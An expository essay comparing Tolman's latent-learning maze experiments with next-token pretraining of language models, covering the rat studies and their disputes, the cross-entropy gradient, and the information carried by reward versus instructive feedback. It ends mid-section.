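# Why next-token pretraining is not reward-free learning in Tolman's sense

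## Latent learning, next-token pretraining and the comparison between them

Latent learning is learning that does not show in behaviour until the learner has a reason to use it. Psychologists first described it in rats that had wandered through a maze without finding food, then ran it well soon after food appeared. Edward Tolman, the American psychologist who did most to make the finding famous, concluded that reward governs what an animal does more than what it learns.

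Next-token pretraining is the long first stage in making a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In this stage, a training program repeatedly adjusts the model so that it better predicts how existing text continues. Developers reward the model for good answers only later, after it has acquired most of its knowledge, so pretraining can look like a much larger-scale version of the latent learning Tolman studied in rats.

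### The law of effect and the maze

Tolman's opponents, the stimulus-response psychologists, held that a rat learns a maze by strengthening connections between what it senses at a junction and the turn it makes there. Some thought that frequent pairing was enough to strengthen a connection. Others relied on the law of effect, which Edward Thorndike had formulated after watching cats escape from boxes. Under this law, satisfaction after a response strengthens the link between the situation and that response, and discomfort weakens it. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, use the same idea when they describe habits as behaviour "stamped in by past reinforcement". If the law of effect fully explained maze learning, a rat that never found food in a maze should learn almost nothing about the route, because nothing would stamp in the right turns.

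UCF's *Psych in Real Life*, a teaching text, describes an experiment in which Tolman ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze. One group found food at the end on every run, another never found any, and the third found none until the eleventh day. Up to then, the third group had made little progress. Afterwards their errors dropped abruptly, whereas under the law of effect they should have improved slowly, like beginners. They had apparently been learning the layout during the ten days without food.

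Tolman called what such rats acquire a "cognitive map", and most later writers take this to mean a stored representation of the maze. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues instead that the map was a metaphor, and sometimes an actual diagram, for causal relationships that psychologists could trace in behaviour. The comparison with language models does not depend on which reading is right. To credit a learner with knowledge it has not shown, researchers need only find that, once it has a reason to do well, it does better than a learner without the same experience.

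### Pretraining and post-training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During pretraining, the model receives passages from a fixed body of text, mostly web pages, books and computer code, and computes these probabilities at each position. The training program then slightly changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually comes next more probable. No person has to label the correct answers, because the text already contains them.

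Pretraining produces a base model, a language model that has had no further training. It continues text fluently but is not necessarily helpful. Given the line "How do I descale a kettle?", a base model may write three more household questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. It may do so even if it could have completed a page of correct descaling instructions.

Post-training is the later training that shapes how a base model responds. As RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* puts it, pretraining optimizes next-token prediction and not the behaviour of an assistant. The same course material lists three kinds of post-training:

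- instruction tuning, in which the model learns from worked examples of requests and good responses;
- preference tuning, in which people compare responses and training moves the model towards the ones they prefer;
- reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as a comparison with the known answer to a maths problem, supplies the reward.

Instruction tuning normally involves no reward. It applies the same token-by-token correction as pretraining to a different kind of text. The nearest counterpart in the maze would be an experimenter who leads the rat along the correct path by hand.

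### The comparison at its strongest

The comparison matches pretraining to the unrewarded days in the maze and post-training to the day food appears. During pretraining, nobody rewards the model for being helpful or correct, just as the late-fed rats at first got no food for reaching the end of the maze. The model still learns grammar, facts and programming languages. Much of this does not show in a base model's behaviour, just as the rats' knowledge of the maze did not show in their early runs. Once rewards are introduced, useful behaviour develops much sooner than it could have without the earlier learning.

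That speed is the best argument for the comparison. A reward in post-training is often a single number for a whole answer, and conveying a chemistry textbook through such numbers would take far too long. If a model answers chemistry questions well after being rewarded for good answers, it must have learned most of the chemistry beforehand. The likeness may also go deeper than the order of events. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* treats predicting what comes next as the most powerful learning algorithm in humans as well as in AI.

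This is a natural reading of the two bodies of research and worth examining, although the nearest published comparisons are about something else. Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, let mice run for ten days through virtual corridors with natural textures on the walls and no reward. They then trained these mice to lick for water in one corridor and not in another, alongside mice with no such experience and mice that had seen only striped gratings. After five days, all the groups told the corridors apart well, but the mice that already knew the textures learned faster. The paper likens this result both to artificial neural networks that benefit from pretraining and to earlier maze experiments, but its subject is the visual cortex of mice. Faster learning is also a weaker result than the abrupt change in Tolman's maze, since the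 mice still had to learn the task.

In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply Tolman's idea to language models that had already been through pretraining and instruction tuning. In the unrewarded phase, the models answered questions and then trained on their own answers, with every answer treated as equally good. A later phase introduced rewards. The equivalents of Tolman's empty maze and food are therefore both stages of post-training, and the analogy does not cover pretraining.

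Researchers had already tried the idea on other artificial systems. In one test in *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (2018), a simulated agent explores a T-shaped maze with an object in each arm. After a delay, the agent returns to the maze and finds one of the two objects displayed in the middle. This agent moves around and looks at things, so it resembles the rat more than a language model in pretraining does.

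Researchers also disagree about whether AI systems show latent learning. Xiong and colleagues report that language models do, while Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, hold that AI systems mostly fail to. Part of the disagreement is over what the term means. Xiong and colleagues identify latent learning by the absence of reward, whereas Lampinen and colleagues define it as learning information that is irrelevant to the present task but might be useful in a future one. A system could easily meet one definition and not the other.

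### Three claims in one distinction

Latent learning is the standard illustration of the learning–performance distinction, which separates what a learner has acquired from what it does on a given occasion. People who appeal to this distinction may mean any of three claims. The dissociation claim is that a learner can know more than it shows. The acquisition claim is that a learner can acquire knowledge without reward. The reward-as-performance claim is that reward changes what a learner shows but not what it has stored. Each claim can be true where the others are false, but they are easy to confuse. Simply Psychology's *Latent Learning*, a popular account, combines the acquisition and dissociation claims in a single sentence about what rats can do.

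The dissociation claim, that a learner can know more than it shows, can be true even when the acquisition claim and the reward-as-performance claim are false. For example, a rat might learn a maze with food at the end of every run, and the experimenter might then feed it until it wants no more. Back in the maze, it dawdles and sniffs about in the blind alleys, although it still knows the route. But it needed food to learn the route, and the food changed what it stored, so the other two claims are false of it. Similarly, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) describe biomedical facts that are present in a language model's weights but that the model does not reliably produce. This is evidence for dissociation, but it does not establish what part reward might play in learning.

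Suppose a weather program revises its estimates every evening using that day's weather, and always publishes all of them. The acquisition claim is true of this program, because it acquires knowledge without reward. The dissociation claim is false, because the program publishes everything it learns. Now suppose its owners begin to reward it for forecasts that please viewers, and its estimates shift towards sunshine. The reward-as-performance claim is then false too, because reward has changed what the program stores.

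The reward-as-performance claim is harder to isolate. If a rat has learned a maze for food and now runs it without error, it might run faster when the experimenter doubles the food. The larger reward would then have changed its running but taught it nothing about the route, even though the rat had no hidden knowledge of the route beforehand and had needed food to learn it. This example works only because it covers one stage of the rat's training. Anyone who holds that reward never changes what a learner stores, at any stage, must also accept the acquisition claim, unless all the knowledge is inborn.

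The stage of training matters for language models too, because the acquisition claim is mainly about pretraining and the reward-as-performance claim is about the parts of post-training that use reward. The acquisition claim might be completely true of a model that later learns new things from reward.

### Two meanings of "reward-free"

The term "reward-free" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the learner has no incentive (an outcome it will work for, such as food in the goal box). It can also mean that the learner gets no teaching signal, so nothing corrects what it does or expects.

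Whether an outcome is an incentive depends on drive, an internal state such as hunger that makes some outcomes worth pursuing. Dolan and Dayan give the example of thirsty animals that learn to press a lever, some for water and some for a sodium solution. When experimenters later deprive them of salt, the animals that used to get sodium press more eagerly than the others, even though the lever now delivers nothing. They had learned about the salt during training, when pressing the lever earned them a reward but they had no incentive to seek salt.

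A learner can also have a teaching signal without any incentives. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, simulate latent learning with an agent that estimates how often it will visit each place in a maze, given where it is now. After a step, the agent can compare its estimate with where it ended up and correct the estimate. It does not use reward to make these estimates, so it can improve them in a maze that contains no reward.

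Next-token pretraining belongs in the same category because it involves no incentive but plenty of correction. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, however, argues on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that imitation learning is just reinforcement learning with episodes one token long, in which the model receives reward in proportion to how well it predicted the true token. On this description, pretraining provides reward at every token. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, took nearly the opposite view when Patel interviewed him, saying that large language models have no ground truth because they do not predict what will happen next in the world.

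Patel's description is formally possible, but it blurs the useful distinction between evaluative and instructive feedback. Reward is evaluative. It indicates how good the learner's chosen output was, and the learner must find out whether another would have been better. Pretraining supplies instructive feedback, which identifies the right output. Sutton's objection is a good one against the idea that a model learns what is true, and Patel himself grants that the model learns what a person was likely to say. But the text does contain a definite next token, which is all the correction requires.

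Pretraining is reward-free if the term means that the learner has no incentive, but it is about as far from reward-free as training can get if the term means that the learner has no teaching signal. A defender of the comparison can reasonably reply that the rat may also correct its expectations, as the simulated agent does. This narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because the rat's corrections would apply to its expectations about places, not to the turns that the experimenter counts. In a language model, pretraining corrects the same probabilities that the model later uses to produce text.

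The main disanalogies are these:

- Pretraining corrects the model's output at every token, while nobody corrected the turns of a rat in an empty maze.
- A rat chooses where to go, and the way it explores affects how much it learns, whereas a model in pretraining gets the next passage of text whatever it predicted.
- A rat has drives such as hunger and thirst, and a model in pretraining has no obvious counterpart to them.
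- Experimenters held back food that the rat would have worked for and later supplied it, but developers hold back nothing that a model in pretraining would work for.
- The corridors of a maze contain no record of how others solved it, apart perhaps from a scent trail, while a model's training text is full of people explaining, persuading and solving problems in pursuit of their own goals.
- Tolman took food to give the rat a reason to use what it had already learned, whereas post-training changes the model's parameters and may add knowledge as well as bring it out.

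## What the maze experiments showed, and whether they were free of reward

Hugh Blodgett, working in Tolman's laboratory at Berkeley, published the first latent-learning experiment in 1929 and named the effect. Psychologists ran dozens of variations over the next thirty years. They argued over whether the rats knew more than their running showed, and whether the experimenters had removed all reward from the maze or only its most obvious form.

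### Hungry rats in a maze without food

Blodgett's maze had six units, each with a true path and a blind alley, and every entry into a blind alley counted as an error. Doors kept the rats from turning back, so even a rat that had learned nothing would reach the end. Each rat made one run a day. One group found food at the end every day, another first found it on the third day, and the remaining group on the seventh. On days without food in the maze, the rats ate in their home cages about two hours after the run.

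The rats that first found food on the seventh day made almost no visible progress before then. Croake (1973), in *Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento*, a critical review of this research, reports that they entered as many blind alleys that day as on the first. After they found the food, their errors fell almost immediately to about the level of the rats that had found it from the start. The group that first found food on the third day improved just as abruptly.

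Tolman and Charles Honzik published a larger version, the famous three-group experiment, in 1930, although Tolman later said that Honzik had done the work. Their maze had fourteen T-shaped units, and the graph in Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* covers 22 days of running. The late-fed rats first found food on day 11. On day 12 they performed as well as the rats that had found food every day, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook caption. Ormrod (2008) reports that the late-fed rats later outperformed them.

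The rats that never found food serve as the control for this result, showing how much rats improve just by running the same maze every day. Textbooks differ on what happened to them. A caption in Hockenbury's psychology textbook mentions only that they made many errors while wandering. Ormrod notes that both unfed groups improved somewhat before any food appeared. Blodgett's unfed rats apparently did not, but his result may have been unusual. In his doctoral thesis, *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning* (1957), Philip Jensen points out that when the psychologist Reynolds repeated Blodgett's experiment, the rats' learning did show in better running. He adds that rats can learn to avoid blind alleys in as little as fifteen minutes.

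Improvement without food is still learning without food, so it is consistent with the acquisition claim. But it weakens the evidence for the dissociation claim, because learning that already shows in a rat's running is not latent. In Tolman and Honzik's experiment, only the drop in errors between day 11 and day 12 is evidence of hidden knowledge. That drop was large, but the rats had already improved before it, contrary to what a reader of the Hockenbury caption might assume.

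### Sated rats among food and water

Tolman thought the best demonstration of latent learning came from outside his own laboratory, in an experiment that Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt ran at the University of Iowa. Spence was not an ally of Tolman's, and *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, a memoir article, describes him as perhaps the most prominent animal-learning psychologist in the stimulus-response tradition.

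Spence and Lippitt used a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. Before each day's runs, they let the rats eat and drink their fill. The rats then made four runs a day for seven days, two to each side. After every run, the experimenters moved the rat from the end box to a living cage with other rats, which was enough to keep it running. For the test, they made some of the rats hungry and others thirsty. On the first test run, the hungry rats went left more often than right, and the thirsty rats did the opposite.

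Croake reports that the experimenters made rats thirsty if they had preferred the food side during training, and hungry if they had preferred the water side, so an old preference for one side could not explain the correct choices. But the rats failed to switch sides the next day, when the experimenters swapped hunger and thirst, which weakens the result. Paul Meehl and Kenneth MacCorquodale later got rats to make this switch in a T-shaped maze with an extra turn at the end of each arm. Croake suggests the extra turns made the two sides easier to tell apart.

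Blodgett's experiment and the Iowa experiment are both standard examples of latent learning. Blodgett withheld the incentive from rats that had the drive, since they were hungry throughout, whereas the Iowa rats found food and water on their runs but lacked the drive.

The Iowa design is the cleaner test of the dissociation claim, even though Blodgett's produced the more dramatic graph. When one of Blodgett's rats found food on the seventh day, it learned that this maze had food at the end, so its next run drew on both old and new knowledge. The Iowa rats learned nothing new about the maze before their test. Only their own condition had changed, so a correct first choice must have come from what they had learned while sated.

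### Four designs and a mixed record

In 1951 Donald Thistlethwaite published a critical review of the experiments in *Psychological Bulletin*, with 76 references by Philip Jensen's count. He sorted the experiments into four designs, which later psychologists cited by number. The names in this table are descriptive.

| Design | What the rats do first | What changes for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed food | Rats make a series of runs with little or no reward, as in Blodgett's experiment | The experimenter puts food at the end |
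| Free exploration | Rats wander about the empty maze, or live in it for short periods | The experimenter puts food in the maze |
| Sated training | Rats that want neither food nor water run to both, as in the Iowa experiment | The experimenter makes the rats hungry or thirsty |
| Irrelevant goal | Hungry or thirsty rats run in a maze that also holds something they do not need at the time | The experimenter satisfies the old need and creates the other one |

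Dolan and Dayan describe an experiment with thirsty animals and a sodium solution that has the same structure as the irrelevant-goal design but uses a lever instead of a maze.

Free-exploration experiments allow a better control group than delayed-food experiments. When food is delayed, the late-fed rats have already practiced for days before their first rewarded run, unlike the always-fed rats, and the two groups may also differ in hunger and in how much the experimenters have handled them. Philip Jensen argues that these differences leave the delayed-food design without an adequate control group. In a free-exploration experiment, the control rats can spend the same number of hours in a different enclosure, as they did in Haney's 1931 experiment. His experimental rats explored a maze for 72 hours over four nights, while his control rats spent the nights in a rectangular alley with no blind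 alleys. Both groups then ran the maze for food once a day for 18 days. Croake reports that the explorers made half as many errors as the control rats at the start and continued to make fewer until the end.

Other experimenters failed to find latent learning. Among the delayed-food experiments, Croake counts six positive results, including those of Blodgett and of Tolman and Honzik, and two failures, by Reynolds and by Meehl and MacCorquodale. For free exploration, he counts nine positive results and two failures. The count of nine is generous because it includes Karn and Porter's experiment, in which Croake reports that the differences were not statistically significant. Sated training produced several positive results, but Kendler found no latent learning in 1947, and neither did Maltzman when he placed a companion rat beyond each end box. Philip Jensen describes the results of the sated-training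 and irrelevant-goal experiments as highly contradictory.

Reviewers who believed in latent learning had explanations for the failures. Thistlethwaite pointed out that Reynolds had used rats with experience of other mazes. Croake thinks the food mattered, because Blodgett had given hungry and thirsty rats a wet mash, while those who failed to repeat his result had used dry food. He also notes that Kendler tested only twelve rats. These explanations are plausible, but the reviewers reached them after seeing the results. They also examined the failures more severely than the successes, although a sample of twelve could produce a false positive as well as a false negative.

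Philip Jensen places Thistlethwaite with Tolman among the cognitive theorists, who held that rats learn what leads to what. Thistlethwaite also ran an experiment in which he trained sated rats. One group found wet mash in the maze on both of its daily runs, and another found it on only one. After 22 hours without food, both groups chose the correct arm more often than chance, and they did equally well. Croake, who reviewed the field in 1973, likewise concluded that latent learning is real when experimenters control carefully for reward and other influences. The positive results are too many and too varied in design to dismiss, but the effect evidently depends on details such as the type of food and how distinctive the end boxes are.

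### Whether anything rewarded the rats

Removing food from a maze does not necessarily remove reward. A rat that reaches the end still gets out of the maze, and it may also get company, a familiar cage and eventually a meal. Tolman accepted this, and described the Iowa rats' return to the living cage as a very mild reward.

The concession matters little in that experiment, because the rats went to the living cage after runs to either arm and ran to each arm equally often. The cage might have rewarded running, but it gave the rats no reason to go left when hungry and right when thirsty. Those choices depended on what lay at the end of each arm, and the rats had wanted neither the food nor the water when they found them.

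Blodgett's experiment is harder to defend as reward-free. Only the true path led to the end of the maze, so a correct turn brought the rat closer to leaving, and a blind alley delayed it. Leaving could therefore have strengthened correct turns a little, even without food. The meal in the home cage is less likely to have done so. Stimulus-response theorists who relied on reward held that it strengthens the responses that come most closely before it, and by the time of the meal, two hours later, correct and wrong turns were almost equally far in the past.

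MacCorquodale and Meehl found evidence for another hidden reward. In 1951 they built a copy of Blodgett's maze and let hungry rats explore it for two days without food or water. When they then placed the rats at the entrance, the rats already tended to avoid the blind alleys. No ordinary reward was present, so they concluded that escaping from a blind alley was itself rewarding. A follower of Tolman could instead say that the rats had learned where the alleys led. The experiment does not show which explanation is right, because a rat that reaches a dead end is frustrated and also learns where the alley leads.

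Disputes like this are hard to settle unless someone can identify a reward independently of the learning it is supposed to explain. Meehl (1950) quotes a passage arguing that if psychologists can measure a reward's strength only by how much learning it produces, they cannot use that strength to explain the learning. Anyone who found that unfed rats had learned a maze could then infer that something had rewarded them, and no experiment could count as reward-free. The same passage includes a partial solution. Something that rewards an animal in one situation, as food does, should also reward it in others. To argue that the living cage taught rats a maze, a critic should therefore show that rats will learn an unrelated task to reach that cage.

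Experimenters could also design the test so that a hidden reward would not help the rats. Buxton let rats explore a twelve-unit maze for three nights, but he varied where he put them in and took them out so that leaving the maze would not make the end box attractive. Later he placed each rat, hungry, in that box with food. He let it take a few bites, then moved it to the start to see whether it could find its way back. Croake reports that the rats that had explored the maze succeeded.

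Seward used a similar procedure in 1949 with a simpler T-shaped maze. His rats explored it for half an hour on each of three days. On the fourth day they explored for three more minutes, then waited elsewhere for about 25 minutes. Seward then put each rat into one of the end boxes, where it found food for the first time, and moved it to the start. Most of the rats turned toward the box where they had found food. Control rats that had not explored the maze, but were otherwise treated the same, did no better than chance.

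These experiments are the hardest for the law of effect to explain. Seward carried the rat to the food, so the rat had not made a turn that the food could strengthen. An unnoticed reward during the earlier exploration would not explain the choice either, since it could not have favoured the side where Seward later put the food. The rat had to combine what it had learned while exploring with what it had just found in the box. It also needed cues from its surroundings. In a further experiment, Seward removed the cues inside the maze for some rats and hid the room from others by covering the alleys with cloth, and both groups then chose correctly no more often than chance.

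Tolman's objection to the law of effect was narrower than the claim that learning needs no reward. In the autobiographical sketch that forms the main part of Ritchie's *Edward Chace Tolman* (1964), Tolman writes that he objected to a mechanical picture in which pleasantness reaches the animal after the event, "as from a squirt gun", and strengthens whichever connections it used last. He did not object to the idea that motivation is important in learning. Ritchie, who had worked with Tolman, credits him with exposing the ambiguities in the belief that learning requires reward. The record supports this better than the stronger claim that he refuted the belief.

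### The reply from Hull and Spence

Clark Hull was Tolman's main rival and a strong influence on Spence. His theory held that reward builds habits by reducing a need such as hunger. Croake reports that the latent-learning experiments led Hull to revise it. The revision separated the strength of a habit from the strength of the tendency to act on it, and made that tendency depend partly on the incentive. In simplified form:

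reaction potential = habit strength × drive × incentive

Reaction potential is the tendency to make a particular response at a particular moment. It is the product of habit strength, which is learned, and drive and incentive, which motivate the response. Because these factors are multiplied, a change in incentive can greatly change behaviour without any change in habit strength.

This could produce Blodgett's result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that several days of unfed running have given the correct turn a habit strength of 0.3 and the wrong turn 0.2, perhaps because leaving the maze is mildly rewarding. With drive at 1 and incentive at 0.1, the reaction potentials are 0.03 and 0.02. If a rat's tendencies vary from moment to moment by about 0.05, it will choose almost at random. Food then raises the incentive to 1 and the potentials to 0.3 and 0.2, so the rat mostly turns correctly.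 Its errors fall abruptly, although the food has not strengthened its habits.

Meehl and MacCorquodale proposed a related explanation, which Philip Jensen considers the most satisfactory stimulus-response account. They suggested that when a rat finds food, it comes to associate the maze with eating. On its next run the maze arouses an additional drive, which multiplies a small existing difference in habit. The explanation requires unfed rats to have begun favouring the correct turns before the food appears, so the modest improvement that Ormrod reports in the unfed groups is useful to Tolman's opponents.

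Hull and Spence accepted the dissociation claim, that a rat can learn something without showing it in its behaviour. They also accepted part of the reward-as-performance claim, that a change of incentive can alter performance without altering habit. They still disputed the acquisition claim, because they held that some reward, however weak, was needed to build the habit. According to Philip Jensen, the field's focus shifted in the same direction. Blodgett had asked whether learning must show in performance, but by the 1950s psychologists mostly wanted to know whether learning required reward.

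The reply also works less well for the Iowa experiment, in which the rats had run equally often to both arms for the same mild reward. Multiplying two equal habits by the same drive and incentive leaves them equal, so the equation alone cannot explain why a hungry rat goes left. The incentive would have to be greater for the arm with food, and the rat must have learned this while it had no interest in eating. A theory that allows a rat to learn where food is under those conditions is close to Tolman's.

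Philip Jensen tested a third possibility, elicitation theory, which involves neither reward nor a map. It holds that a rat that keeps getting stuck in a blind alley gradually becomes less attracted to the alley's sights and smells, and so drifts towards the true path. Jensen's first test was an ordinary free-exploration experiment on 21 rats, all of which had already found food in a smaller maze of the same kind. That experience should have weakened the effect that Meehl and MacCorquodale relied on, but the rats that had explored the test maze still did better than the controls. In a second experiment, Jensen removed the blind alleys during exploration, and the advantage disappeared. There was also no advantage in a third experiment, which used an open network of paths with no blind alleys.

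Jensen concluded that rats in such experiments mostly learn to avoid blind alleys. His results are a good reason not to assume that a rat that makes fewer errors knows the layout, but they are weaker evidence that it doesn't. A real difference can easily go undetected in groups this small, and a rat gains less from knowing the way in an open network with many routes to the food. A general reluctance to enter blind alleys also doesn't explain why Seward's rats chose the side of the maze that had food.

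### Textbook accounts and the shortcut maze

Little of this dispute reached students. Robert Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, Latent Learning, and Cognitive Maps*, examined 48 introductory psychology textbooks published between 1948 and 2004 and found several persistent errors:

- Textbooks present the experiments as unequivocal proof that learning does not require reinforcement.
- They tell students that behavioural theories could not account for the results.
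- They describe B. F. Skinner as a stimulus-response psychologist who thought reinforcement necessary for learning.
- They treat the cognitive map as the only possible explanation and rarely question it.

His criticism is about what the experiments prove, and they could still have found a real effect even if he is right. The first two errors matter most for the comparison with language models. A writer who compares pretraining to the maze experiments because both lack reward is assuming that the experiments proved learning without reward, which they did not establish with certainty. Hull's revised theory, plausible or not, is a clear counterexample to the second error, at least for the delayed-food experiments.

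Later versions of another Tolman experiment have also cast doubt on the cognitive map. In 1946 Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish trained rats to reach food by a roundabout route, then blocked it and offered a fan of new paths, in what is known as the sunburst maze. Of 53 rats, 19 chose the path that led almost straight to the food's location. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, reviewed 47 such experiments, including the original, and found that subjects took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of them.

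Latent learning does not depend on the sunburst result. The sunburst rats found food at the end of their training runs, so the experiment could not have shown that rats learn without reward. It tested whether they can work out a route they have never taken, which is much harder than remembering where an alley leads. A rat might know which turns end in a wall and which arm holds water without having an overall map. MacCorquodale and Meehl made a similar distinction in 1954. According to Delmore, they granted that Tolman's experiments embarrassed his stimulus-response rivals, but they thought his arguments for cognitive maps were obscure and inadequate.

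### What rats can settle about the three claims

Animal experiments support the dissociation claim best. An experimenter can change a rat's needs, or place it next to food, and then record its next choice, before it can relearn the route. If rats with earlier experience of the maze choose correctly and rats without it do not, the difference must come from something the experienced rats had already stored. The experiments provide less evidence about the form in which the rats stored it.

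They support the acquisition claim only in a limited sense. Experimenters can remove food, make the remaining rewards equal for every choice, and postpone the decision about where to put the food until exploration is over. Rats still learn under these conditions, so differences in reward are not necessary for learning which way leads where. But no experimenter can remove every motive from a living animal. A rat that explores has some reason to move, whether curiosity, discomfort or the hope of getting out, and finding something new may itself be rewarding. (Later experiments varied how rats explored beforehand, which bears on the same question.)

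The rats also received information about the consequences of each turn, even when the experiments removed incentives. A rat that entered a blind alley met a wall, and one that took the true path reached the next junction. Because the rats had this information when they learned without food, the results cannot show that an animal learns without any teaching signal.

The claim that reward affects performance rather than learning has the least support. Even in Blodgett's maze, finding food taught the rats that the maze contained food. In *Reward magnitude shifts*, Wagner and Thomas tested whether the size of a reward has lasting effects. They trained one group of rats to run along an alley for large amounts of food and another for small amounts. They then gave both groups small rewards until the two groups ran equally well, and finally gave both the larger reward. The rats that had first received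 large rewards sped up faster, so the earlier rewards had produced a difference that was not visible while the groups ran equally well.

Those rats may have retained an expectation about food rather than greater skill at running. Tolman could easily have accepted this, since he considered food one of the things a rat learns about. But if rats store information about their rewards and use it later, then reward affects what they learn as well as how they perform.

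## How prediction error teaches a language model at every token

In the maze experiments, rats still learned where each turn led when the experimenters took away their food. Next-token pretraining has no equivalent of that food, but it does have a teaching signal, which is much easier to examine than a rat's because engineers wrote it down as a formula.

### The loss and its gradient

At each position in a text, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these logits into probabilities:

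pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and pᵢ is its probability. The probabilities add up to 1, so one token can become more probable only if others become less probable.

The training program then looks up the token that actually comes next, here called c, and computes the cross-entropy loss:

L = −log p_c

The loss is zero if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is the token's surprisal in bits. The loss is 1 bit if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and 2 bits if the probability was one quarter.

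To reduce the loss, the program needs the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each logit rose slightly. With natural logarithms, substituting the softmax formula into the loss gives

L = −z_c + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The first term contributes −1 to the gradient for the correct token and nothing for the others. The derivative of the second term with respect to zᵢ is exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is just pᵢ. The gradient is therefore

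∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − tᵢ

where tᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token. Engineers call this list of a single 1 and many 0s a one-hot target. The gradient is what the model predicted minus what occurred, so it is a prediction error in the most literal sense.

Suppose a model with a four-token vocabulary receives the text "She set the teaspoon down on the", and the next token is "saucer". The model gave "saucer" a probability of 0.15, so the loss is −log₂ 0.15, or about 2.74 bits.

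| Token | Probability | Target | Gradient | Probability after one large step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| table | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| tray | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| saucer | 0.15 | 1 | −0.85 | 0.38 |
| piano | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last column shows what happens if the program subtracts the whole gradient from the logits once. Real training takes much smaller steps, and it changes the model's parameters rather than the logits directly. Since many predictions share the same parameters, correcting a prediction about saucers can also affect the model's predictions about cups.

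Every token in the vocabulary has an entry in the gradient, although only one of them occurred. The model is also corrected at every position in the text. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) illustrates this with the code of nanoGPT, a small language model, in which the training program shifts the text by one position to get the targets and computes the loss at all positions in parallel. A passage of a thousand tokens therefore supplies about a thousand corrections. The context for each prediction is the real text, not the model's earlier guesses, a practice known as teacher forcing.

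### Learning from a verdict instead of an answer

Reinforcement learning would handle the teaspoon differently. In policy-gradient methods, the kind developers mostly use for language models, the model samples a token and receives a reward. The program then raises the sampled token's logit and lowers the others in proportion to the reward.

Suppose the reward is 1 for "saucer" and 0 for any other token. In 85% of attempts, the model samples a wrong token and gets no reward, so its logits don't change. In the other 15%, its logits change exactly as they would in pretraining. The average change is therefore in the same direction as in pretraining, but 0.15 times as large.

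Most methods also subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, so that the model can learn from failures. With a baseline of 0.15, a model that samples "table" gets a score of −0.15. The program then lowers the logit of "table" by 0.075 and raises those of "tray", "saucer" and "piano" by 0.045, 0.0225 and 0.0075. The wrong answer "tray" gains twice as much as the right answer, "saucer", because the feedback shows only that "table" failed.

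In practice, evaluative and instructive feedback differ in how long a model may have to search for the right output. With evaluative feedback, a model that guessed at random among 100,000 tokens would be right about once in 100,000 attempts. Pretraining gives instructive feedback, so the model gets the right token after its first attempt.

Longer answers make the search even harder. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that a reward for the final outcome doesn't directly show which reasoning steps were useful. If every attempt fails, the model may have nothing to learn from. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) compares a pass/fail reward with one that also credits each part of a proof that succeeds. On code generation, models trained with the pass/fail reward reached 71.0%, compared with 93.5% for those trained with partial credit.

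The same experiment also shows that instructive feedback is not always better. A third method trained the model to imitate the benchmark's own finished proofs, and it did worst, falling below the untrained model. According to the paper, a finished proof shows what a successful repair looks like, but not which repair to try when the current one is failing.

### How much information each signal carries

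An episode is one complete attempt at a task. A pass/fail reward carries at most 1 bit of information per episode, and it carries that much only when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds with probability s, the average information is

−s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂ (1 − s)

This comes to 0.61 bits for a success rate of 15%, but only 0.08 bits for a rate of 1%, because an expected failure provides little information. In the teaspoon example, learning the actual next token provides 1.65 bits on average, if the model's probabilities are accurate. A verdict on a single guess can never provide more information than the right answer, since anyone who knows the right answer can work out the verdict.

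The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates the difference for full-sized models. Picking one token out of a typical vocabulary takes about 16 bits, which is the most an untrained model can learn from a token. Once the model has learned how common each token is, the figure falls to about 11 bits, and for most of pretraining it is about 3. A model that reasons for more than 10,000 tokens before receiving a pass/fail reward gets less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that require a million tokens, the figure is a hundred times lower.

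Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* describes a reinforcement-learning run on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the run supplied at most 320,000 bits. At 3 bits per token, pretraining would supply as much from about 107,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. The researchers predicted from this kind of arithmetic that reinforcement learning would need very few adjustable parameters. They found that training a small add-on of about 3 million parameters worked as well as training all 8 billion of the model's parameters.

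Rewards do not have to be this sparse. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) calculates that a score from 1 to 10 can carry up to 3.3 bits, while written feedback of 1,024 tokens could in theory carry about 17,600. Written feedback is also somewhat more instructive and less evaluative than a score, because it can describe what a better answer would contain.

Figures for pretraining overstate what a model learns, because much of a token's surprise is noise. On average, the loss has two parts:

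average loss = unpredictability of the text + error in the model's probabilities

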